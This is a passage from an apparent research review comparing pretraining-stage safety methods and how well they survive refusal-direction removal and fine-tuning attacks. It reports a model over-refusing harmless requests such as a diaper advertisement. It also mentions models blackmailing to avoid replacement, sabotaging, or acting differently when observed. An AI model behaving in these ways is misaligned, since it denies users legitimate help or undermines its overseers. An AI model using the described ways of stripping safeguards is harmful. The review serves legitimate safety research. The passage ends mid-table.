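The method starts by scoring web text for harm. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used 10,000 rated examples to train a small classifier. They also had a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, score the text using written instructions, and kept the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. The choice of scoring model mattered because the Llama models they tried often gave a 4 or 5 to text that human reviewers had scored 0.

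Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with a score of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. It used 12 prompts, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and how it was connected to racism.

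The researchers turned text with a score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations to vary the dialogues. They then had the Llama model turn the dialogues into articles about the moral questions involved, and called these articles moral education data.

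In the last step, the researchers added warnings to harmful passages by inserting a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions. A harmful passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 tags. They never put the tag in safe text, so the model learns to give it a higher probability when the surrounding text is harmful.

### Using the tags to choose words

That probability is useful when the model writes an answer. Maini and colleagues designed a way of generating text, SafeBeam, that keeps several candidate answers at once and extends each of them one token at a time. For every extended candidate, it calculates

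risk = P(the next token is the tag | request and answer so far)

SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates with the highest risk, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and risks of 25%, 2%, 15% and 1%. Ordinary generation would favour the 40% candidate. SafeBeam discards the 40% and 20% candidates and favours the 30% candidate.

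SafeBeam compares the candidates with each other and has no fixed limit on risk, so it keeps half of them even if every likely continuation is harmful.

### What the training achieved without SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues measured attack success after pretraining, after post-training that included ordinary safety data, and after further fine-tuning on school maths problems.

| Model | After pretraining | After post-training | After maths problems |
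|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety Pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety Pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After the maths problems, the rate was 38.8% with ordinary pretraining and 8.3% (8.4% in the paper's abstract) with Safety Pretraining plus SafeBeam. The training data alone brought the rate down to 23.0%. Anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without SafeBeam, so 23.0% is the more relevant figure for an open-weight model.

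SafeBeam depends on what the model learned earlier. When the researchers used ordinary pretraining and introduced the tags only in post-training, the rate after the maths problems was about 30%. But that model also hadn't been trained on the rewritten text or the early refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how much the timing of the tags mattered.

Training on the maths problems undid most of the effect of post-training in every case. In the safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam, the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%, which is 80% of its level before post-training, though Maini and colleagues call the increase in their safety-pretrained models "marginal". The ordinary model's rate returned to 88% of its earlier level, and the SafeBeam version's to 72%. These percentages are rough, because the test before post-training asks a base model to continue a text, while the later tests use requests.

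The effect of pretraining lasted much better. Without SafeBeam, the safety-pretrained model was 15.3 percentage points below the ordinary one before post-training and 15.8 points below it after the maths problems. This supports the idea that early training has a lasting effect. A developer who starts early gets a model that is less harmful when its refusals wear off, although they wear off about as easily as the ordinary model's.

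The experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding safety data earlier from the effect of adding more of it, because the safety-pretrained model saw far more safety data than post-training could supply. Sam and colleagues later varied when the same interventions began, and the best starting point depended on whether they used SafeBeam. The ordinary model may also have been unusually fragile. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems, its attack success rate reached only 3.3%.

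### Which data helped

Maini and colleagues added the kinds of data one at a time to see what each contributed. They measured attack success without SafeBeam, after training the models on the maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
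| Moral education added | 23.0% |

Rewritten text lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 2.1. The paper nevertheless says that moral education brought the largest gain. It gives the final rate as 20.0% in the text but 23.0% in the chart, and even with the lower figure, moral education's gain is the smallest of the three. Moral education was added last, though, and might have helped more without the refusal dialogues already in place.

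Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on all of it. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the difference is only 5 points, and changing only the random seed shifted compliance by a median of 5 points in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

Changing the data had little effect on general ability. Maini and colleagues report that the model trained on unfiltered text averaged 42.8% on nine standard tests, and the model trained with all the added data averaged 42.9%. But some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss. On the MMLU exam, where guessing would score 25%, every version scored between 27% and 29%.

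The paper is inconsistent about needless refusals. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its own test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics found no such effect. Li and colleagues later found a clearer problem when they tested the released SafeLM. It refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and it refused to write an advertisement for diapers. Their judge rated 88.7% of its answers to ordinary requests as helpful, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM scored 13.1% on a test of following precise instructions, while the ordinary model scored 27.4%.

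SafeLM also had different post-training from the ordinary model and about six times as much pretraining, so these results can't show which stage caused the extra refusals. SafeLM scored 51.7% on tests of general knowledge, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues trained their self-checking model by adding regular safety judgements to the training text, a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, use a small safety classifier to label each segment as safe or unsafe, and insert the label directly after the segment. If the segment is unsafe, they also add the type of harm to the label, followed by an end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there.

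SafeLM's tags appear at random positions, sometimes before the harmful words they are meant to flag. Li and colleagues' labels always refer to the text just before them. The model writes these labels itself as it answers, so it can generate text in the usual way. Post-training uses the same labels and also teaches the model to judge the user's request before answering.

The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested the judgements separately in each stage of training. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models complied with, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini. The two columns for optimized text use different sets of requests.

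| Where the model learned to judge its text | Harmful opening supplied | Optimized text, AdvBench | Optimized text, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Including judgements only in pretraining gave no protection, apparently because ordinary post-training used a different format and the habit of judging did not carry over. But when post-training continued the habit, having learned it in pretraining cut the remaining successful attacks by between two-fifths and four-fifths. The model trained in both stages also recognized 91.2% of harmful answers, compared with 80.4% for the model that learned to judge only in post-training.

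The advantage might shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and training in both stages gave the lowest attack success at every size. Models that learned the judgements only in post-training did not catch up, but they got better at recognizing harm quickly as they grew. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger model might need the judgements only in the later part of pretraining, which would also reduce the cost of labelling.

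The habit also lasted longer under harmful fine-tuning when the model had learned it in both stages. Again, the model that started earlier had far more practice, because its pretraining text contained a judgement roughly every hundred words. The result also depended on the company's two protections described earlier, which here meant mixing about 30 of the original post-training examples into the customer's data and beginning every answer with the token that opens a judgement. Without them, harmful fine-tuning removed most of the model's safety, and even fine-tuning on harmless maths problems raised attack success from 0% to 20.75%. Li and colleagues also tried longer judgements that explained how one segment led to the next, but these did not prevent the loss.

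Comparisons between the two methods need care because the training data and scoring clearly made a large difference to the results. On the text-completion test that Maini and colleagues created for base models, they measured attack success rates of 44.1% for their ordinary model and 28.8% for their safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam. Li and colleagues' ordinary base model had a rate of only 9.9% on the same test, lower than that of Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model, and their method reduced it to 2.9%.

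### Removing a direction from safety-pretrained models

Maini and colleagues released the models from each step of their recipe, so others could tamper with each one and see which kinds of data made a difference. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) removed one direction from the activations of ten models, much as in the earlier experiments on the refusal direction. Six were versions of the safety-pretrained model. The others were SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and architecture, and three open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit, and used GPT-5 to identify refusals.

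Of the safety-pretrained versions, the one that combined filtering, rewritten text, refusal dialogues and tags lost the fewest refusals, and it still refused most of the harmful requests after the edit. The version with rewritten text and tags but no refusal dialogues also changed little. The version with rewritten text alone refused the most harmful requests before the edit but answered many of them afterward. The version trained on unfiltered text, the version trained on only the safest text and SmolLM2 also lost refusals.

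Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of data spreads safety more widely through the model, so removing one direction does less damage. They also say that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but they didn't train any version on refusals without also using rewritten text. In the version trained on both, the refusals reduced the damage.

Qwen3 lost no refusals at all, which makes the results harder to interpret. Its developers had not used Maini and colleagues' recipe, so ordinary training can apparently produce the same resistance, unless the edit missed what mattered in this model. There is some reason to suspect it did. Other researchers have found directions that control refusal in earlier Qwen models, and Agnihotri and colleagues say they subtracted each group of requests' average activation from that group's activations before looking for the main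 direction of variation.

Subtracting each group's own average removes the difference between the groups, which is where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. In the earlier example with two numbers, harmful requests averaged (8, 9) and harmless ones (5, 5). After the subtraction, both groups average (0, 0), and the difference of (3, 4) is gone. Any direction found after that reflects how requests vary within each group, and it may overlap with refusal in some models but not in others. The edit clearly affected refusal in several models, but a model that withstood it might not withstand a better-chosen edit.

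The test was also small. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests overall would usually score between 69% and 91% on a sample of 50. Using the same requests before and after the edit reduces this variation, but small differences between versions could still be due to chance. The large losses in some models are more reliable than the ranking of the versions that held up well.

### Fine-tuning the same models

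Results against fine-tuning attacks have been less encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that versions of Maini and colleagues' filtered model did not consistently resist these attacks better than unfiltered models. These versions were also vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Li and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on SafeLM above 75%, even when some of its original post-training data was mixed in to protect it. With SafeBeam, the rate was still above 60%.

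These findings conflict less with those of Agnihotri and colleagues than they seem to, because the attacks and comparisons differ. Removing one direction can only suppress what depends on it, so a model whose refusals depend on several signals may keep refusing. Fine-tuning can change all of those signals together. Circuit breakers likewise did well against hostile prompts but not against fine-tuning. As for the comparisons, Agnihotri and colleagues found the smallest loss in the full recipe, while O'Brien and colleagues looked for a consistent advantage across versions and defences, which could be absent even if one version did well.

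They disagree about how much the recipe changes a model. If it spread safety so widely that it was hard to erase, it should also help at least somewhat against fine-tuning. It may help when the fine-tuning data is harmless, as Maini and colleagues found with maths problems, but it has shown no reliable benefit against deliberate attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues inferred the wider spread from the refusals that remained and did not measure it inside the model.

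Even if the spread is real, it might come from the variety of the safety text rather than from training on it early. Maini and colleagues' full recipe contains much more varied safety text than the simpler versions, and Labunets got a similar effect by varying the refusals in fine-tuning data.

All the safety-pretrained models in these tests have 1.7 billion parameters, so either pattern could change with model size. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both attacks to every version, use several hundred requests, repeat the fine-tuning runs, and include a model that got the same variety of safety data in post-training.

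### Missing knowledge and good tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues found that removing biology text gave lasting protection, so they had to explain why removing harmful text in general did not. Maini and colleagues had already suggested that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to respond to it well. Kenneth Li and colleagues (not the group behind Safety Reflection Pretraining) made a similar argument in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that filtering harmful text sometimes left models less robust to certain prompts, even after safety fine-tuning.

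O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to propensities (what a model tends to do) but not to knowledge. A technical fact is precise and may appear in only a small fraction of the training documents, so a developer can keep it out. But a model can put together an insult from ordinary words even if it has read few insults. Removing insults from the training data leaves that ability largely in place and gives the model fewer examples for learning to tell harmful text from harmless text.

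That distinction matters because post-training has to link refusal to the model's ability to recognize harm, and the earlier evidence on activations suggests that models develop this ability largely during pretraining.

The hypothesis would also explain why Maini and colleagues got better results from rewriting harmful text than from removing it. But O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and no experiment has tested it directly. Maini and colleagues used much smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues and measured compliance instead of knowledge, so these differences could partly explain the contrasting results. A direct test would filter both kinds of text from the same corpus, separately and together, then attack all the resulting models in the same way.

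The closest experiment on knowledge is an artificial one by Li and colleagues. They invented a world of drugs and health outcomes, called MedSafetyWorld, and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. Users could ask what a drug does, including its dangerous side effects, or which drug produces a good outcome. The only forbidden question was which drug would cause a given harm. But a fact about a drug's side effect also answers that question when read in the other direction.

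When the researchers removed only the text that stated the facts in the forbidden direction, the models still worked out answers to 30.6% of forbidden questions if given the opening of the answer, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting that text as warnings instead gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing everything about harmful outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Adding regular safety judgements to the partly filtered data gave rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, with accuracy of 75.0%.

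In this world rewriting was worse than removal, the opposite of what Maini and colleagues found on real web text. That fits the distinction between knowledge and propensity, because a model still learns the fact from a warning that names the drug. The experiment also suggests a limit on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues could remove nearly everything about biological threats with little loss of performance because few legitimate questions in their tests depended on it. But patients and doctors need to know about side effects, so a developer would have to leave facts like these in and rely on training the model when to refuse.

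## Experiments that vary when safety data enters training

A developer can start safety training earlier either by adding safety data at some point before post-training, for example in midtraining, which requires only a little more work on an existing base model, or by including it from the first token, which requires a new pretraining run. Sam et al. and Tice et al. compared these options by training similar models that received safety data at different times. Their results support adding the data before post-training but give little reason to start at the first token. In a later experiment with better controls, starting at the first token improved a model's values but did not make its refusals last longer.

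### Starting at different points in pretraining

Sam and colleagues used the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and harmfulness tags from Safety Pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on text rated safe. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout. All four then went through the same post-training, and some tests came after further training on school maths problems.

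The researchers generated answers both normally and with SafeBeam, which uses the tags to discard risky candidate answers. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths problems | 20% | 0% |
| Optimized text in the request | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

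With ordinary generation, starting safety data at the first token of training was never clearly best. It came closest after the maths problems, where it also did fairly well. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training. Sam and colleagues see this as more evidence that models need some exposure to harmful material, but that model was also trained without the refusals and warnings that the others received.

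The starting point also changed how much safety data each model saw. A model that started at 0% trained on the modified data for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but note that models with more safety data were not consistently safer. The 20% start often beat the 0% start with a fifth less of the modified data, so the amount of data cannot explain that advantage. But the 20% start had twice as much modified data as the 60% start, which could explain why it did better than the 60% start after the maths problems.

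All three schedules kept the safety data in the mix until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore tests only whether adding safety data early helps a model that will get plenty more later. It does not show whether later text would weaken a commitment formed early, because no model received safety data early and then went without it.

Sam and colleagues suspect that a model given safety data too early may pick up only superficial cues, but they did not test this. They trained probes on the models' final layer and found that introducing safety data earlier made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart, especially when the data included tags. This may explain why SafeBeam worked better when safety data was introduced early. With ordinary generation, the clearer separation did not reliably lead to safer answers.

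Starting early did little harm to general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. On trivia questions, the 0% start scored 12.7% and the safe-only model 6.0%, perhaps because rewriting keeps facts that filtering removes. Early starts slightly reduced needless refusals under ordinary generation but slightly increased them with SafeBeam.

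Small differences between the schedules may not mean much, because the researchers seem to have pretrained one model for each schedule and combination of data. Their error bars for attack success come from generating answers several times with the same model.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens and tested how they choose between good and bad actions rather than whether they refuse. For some of these models, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The documents were written in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, and often explained why the AI rejected the bad option.

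The documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the 4,174 test questions. On these questions, they reduced the base model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data had a smaller effect than adding good examples, lowering the two rates to 31% and 22%.

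To study timing, the researchers also added the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. They call this stage the final 1% of base training, although a billion tokens is closer to 0.2% of the total. The table gives the rate of bad choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column shows results with a system prompt that describes the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

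| When the documents appeared | Amount | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion tokens | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| At the very end | 0.5 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, the documents helped more the later they came. Post-training then raised the rate by 4 percentage points in the model that had seen the documents throughout, by 14 points in the model that saw them at the very end, and by 18 in the midtraining model. This is some evidence that the effect of early exposure lasts better. But the model that saw them throughout had also seen eleven times as many of the documents, so the amount of exposure could explain its stability just as well as the timing.

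The final gap, between 13.2% and 15.2%, was small enough to fall within the variation the researchers got by rewording the questions. When they repeated the experiment with most other discussion of AI removed from the corpus, adding the documents at the end gave the best result without a system prompt (11.9%, compared with 15.6% for documents throughout). With the system prompt, including them throughout was better (7.3%, compared with 12.4%). A developer could apparently get most of the benefit with about a tenth of the documents and without repeating pretraining.

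Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout training raised the base model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but the effect reversed after post-training. Without a system prompt, that model then chose badly 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model with no added documents. When the same kind of documents appeared only at the end, the rate after post-training was 45.7%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

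The good documents may also be less necessary than these comparisons suggest. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to existing models that had not trained on those documents. Without a system prompt, Olmo 3 7B chose badly 15.2% of the time, the same rate as the model trained on the documents at the very end. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose badly only 7.7% of the time. The existing models reached similar rates without the documents, but they had more training overall, so these results do not show which stage helped.

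Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% with either kind of late insertion. The largest drops came on simple reasoning tests. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A complete run cost about $35,000, which helps explain why there were no repeats.

### What further training did to the effect

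Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. All the models made bad choices at roughly the same rates as before. The researchers conclude that the effect of the documents persists through harmless fine-tuning and that, in this setting, the models showed no sign of elasticity, a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

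The Python fine-tuning was extensive, but nothing in Python exercises would push a model toward deception or power-seeking. Rates also held steady in the models without the documents, so this test cannot show that tendencies from pretraining last longer than those from post-training. Comparing how long they last would require fine-tuning that erodes at least one of them.

In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and all four developed emergent misalignment. The model pretrained on good examples had no consistent advantage, although its better tendencies had survived training that did not contradict them.

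Midtraining can reduce this problem if developers design it to do so. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that such training lowered the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky advice from 49% to 21% on questions close to that advice, and from 41% to 17% on other questions. But here too, the earlier method had no clear advantage over a later one. Inoculation prompting, which is applied during fine-tuning itself, did better on questions close to the advice and about as well on the others. It adds instructions to misbehave to the bad training examples, so that the model is less likely to misbehave without such instructions.

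### The same data, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) fixed the main flaw in both experiments by keeping the amount of added data the same. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted an assistant to have. A language model then read about 10% of the pretraining documents and added short first-person comments on them, written as an assistant with those values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless.

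One model saw the comments throughout pretraining. Another saw them only in midtraining, when the researchers brought back the annotated documents but trained the model only on the comments. The two models therefore learned to predict the same tokens over the whole run. A third model saw the comments in both stages. The models then received the same post-training, and the researchers tested them on questions about the constitution, moral dilemmas outside the training data, and harmful requests.

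Starting at the first token gave clearly better results on values. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, it reduced risky choices in the dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with waiting for midtraining. Waiting gave almost no improvement over a model that never saw the comments. On the harder constitution questions, the early start had a 14-point advantage. In smaller models with less training, the two advantages were only about 4 and 7 points, so small experiments may understate the benefit.

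Models that saw the comments in midtraining refused harmful requests under attack at least as well as the model that saw them only in their original places throughout pretraining. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the comments may strengthen the refusals a model learns in post-training.

The researchers then tried to break the models' safety training in two ways that earlier experiments had used on ordinary models. Removing the refusal direction made every version vulnerable, and safety fell the most in the versions trained on the comments. Fine-tuning on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting safety training earlier gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the fine-tuning data kept the rate at about 2% in every version.

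This experiment is close to the fair test that the case for starting earlier needs. Models trained on the desired values from the first token lost their refusals about as easily as the others, but their values lasted better. Chemistry training made every model do worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but the early-start models stayed ahead. They also stayed ahead after the removal of the refusal direction.

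Those values may not be deep. Removing the refusal direction targets refusal, so other behaviour could be expected to survive. The chemistry lessons did not contradict the constitution, and nobody fine-tuned the models to abandon it. The researchers also measured values by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, because such small models often hedge when they write freely. A model that gives the right answer a higher probability may still act differently when it has a task to complete.

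The advantage of starting early also depended on post-training. Most of the extra benefit in the dilemmas disappeared when the researchers post-trained on ordinary example answers instead of ones written to match the assistant in the comments, much as it had with the self-checking models of Li, Tang and colleagues. Developers who start early may therefore have to plan both stages together.

The timing experiments give developers little reason to redesign pretraining if they mainly want durable refusals. Adding safety data in midtraining works about as well and lets developers correct mistakes without starting over. Some methods also can't start at the first token. *Safety Mid-Training*, for instance, uses examples that the model writes itself, so the model must first learn to write. The case for starting at the first token is stronger when the goal is to instill broad values, but it relies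 mostly on one experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### Larger models and harder post-training

None of the three timing experiments included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which developers now use extensively to train leading models. Larger experiments in 2026 included it, but they introduced their documents after pretraining. They can show whether the effects of midtraining persist through reinforcement learning, but not whether starting earlier would make the effects more durable.

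OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about good AI behaviour, another on documents about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three copies then received reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and programming, but no safety training.

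On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. But in most chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. In tests that required models to carry out tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make a model more aware of safety as a subject. That would also fit the odd finding that documents about bad AI, spread throughout pretraining, reduced bad choices after post-training.

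Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about the company's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

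The two companies' results need not conflict. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so later training reinforced what the documents had taught. OpenAI left safety out of its later training to isolate the effect of the documents. The effects of early training may last mainly when later training reinforces them. Late training alone also had a large effect in the Anthropic experiments. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on similar situations in which the assistant behaved well and explained its ethical reasoning cut this to about 3%.

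Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about its intended values can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. This is a plausible advantage of starting safety training before post-training, since examples of good behaviour rarely show why the assistant behaved that way.

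Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how far that advantage goes in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about an AI that follows a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about an AI that maximizes profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

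After midtraining on text about the charter, the largest model followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers changed just 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, even though the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Profit-seeking models also changed their behaviour after a few examples that favoured the charter, though less sharply.

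The effect also depended on the kind of later training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In both cases, the examples were consistent with more than one motive.

Baines and colleagues did find some benefit when later training was consistent with the charter. They fine-tuned the 110-billion-parameter model on examples covering five of the charter's seven rules and held out the other two for testing. The model whose midtraining included the charter followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model. Midtraining can therefore fill some gaps in later examples, even though a few contradictory examples can override it.

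Nobody seems to have run the same test on a model that learned the charter from the start of pretraining. Minder and colleagues' early-start models kept more of their values after chemistry training, but that training did not reward the opposite values. If 164 contrary examples had much less effect on an early-start model than on one that learned the charter only in midtraining, that would be strong evidence for changing pretraining.

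## Architecture and training rules that isolate or limit abilities

Filtering and midtraining change the text a model learns from. Developers can also control which parameters a given text updates. In tests on small language models, this removed knowledge about as durably as filtering did. Scientist AI and Guaranteed Safe AI are two well-known proposals for a different kind of system altogether, but nobody seems to have built a general-purpose system of either kind or tested one against attacks.

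### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting marked documents change only certain parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and uses both to make predictions. Training changes each of them by

−(step size) × mask × gradient

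Suppose the gradient for a document about viruses is 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b. With a step size of 0.1 and no masking, a changes by −0.04 and b by −0.06. With a mask of 0 for a and 1 for b, a stays the same and b still changes by −0.06. If the developer uses this mask for every document about viruses, most of what the model learns about them should end up in b, and setting b to zero should remove it. Cloud and colleagues use the same idea but mask the signals that travel back through the network rather than each parameter's gradient.

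They first tried it on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, a code learned from only five of the digits was good enough to redraw the other five, so this separation does not happen by itself.

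Only some of the relevant text has to be marked. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Unmarked words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number. They call this absorption. They think that once the chosen part of the network has learned something about a subject, it also helps to predict unmarked text on that subject, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

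Absorption could give routing an advantage over filtering, since a filtered model learns from every document the filter misses. The researchers tested this by trying to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. When some of these stories were unlabeled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 of them. But routing also made the model worse at other stories. When all the forest and tree stories were labeled, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. In that case, once the researchers corrected for the general damage, routing did no better than RMU, the unlearning method that Che and colleagues had found easy to undo.

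A larger test, on virology in a model with 700 million parameters, also gave limited evidence about tampering. Deleting the chosen parameters at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of virology text. After a short repair on ordinary text and 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the model's loss (prediction error) was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Some virology knowledge had gone, but the retraining was far shorter than the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models, which ran for up to 10,000 steps.

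Cloud and colleagues also used routing to isolate a behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to move around a small grid with a wanted and an unwanted target, using a reward that distinguished the targets only some of the time. Ordinary training produced a program that avoided the unwanted target when it was under observation and went to it otherwise. With routing, the researchers could switch off the part of the program that sought the unwanted target. With 5% of targets under observation, routing worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many under observation.

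That experiment concerns a tendency, but one very different from refusal in a language model. Routing concentrates something in a known place so that it is easy to delete, whereas developers want refusals to be hard to delete. A developer could instead try to concentrate the tendency to comply with harmful requests, then delete it. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a model that still follows other instructions might quickly regain the tendency.

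Cloud and colleagues are concerned that training a model only on its inputs and outputs leaves its internal workings uncontrolled, and that labels for harmful data are always incomplete. Their argument does not rely on refusal training being shallow.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and focused on mislabelled text. They noticed that masking the signals inside the network still let some marked text change the wrong parameters, and disturbed other updates. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally, then sets them to zero for every parameter outside the chosen group.

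It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text marked for removal changes only the chosen parameters.
- Text known to be harmless passes through the network with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual.

To measure how much the model learns from missed text, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

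965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering would have 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

The more realistic test aimed to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Matching ordinary training's performance on other subjects took 5% to 6% more computation. The model retained less biology than either of two models trained on filtered data, and more of the neighbouring subjects than the one trained with the stricter filter. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

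| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
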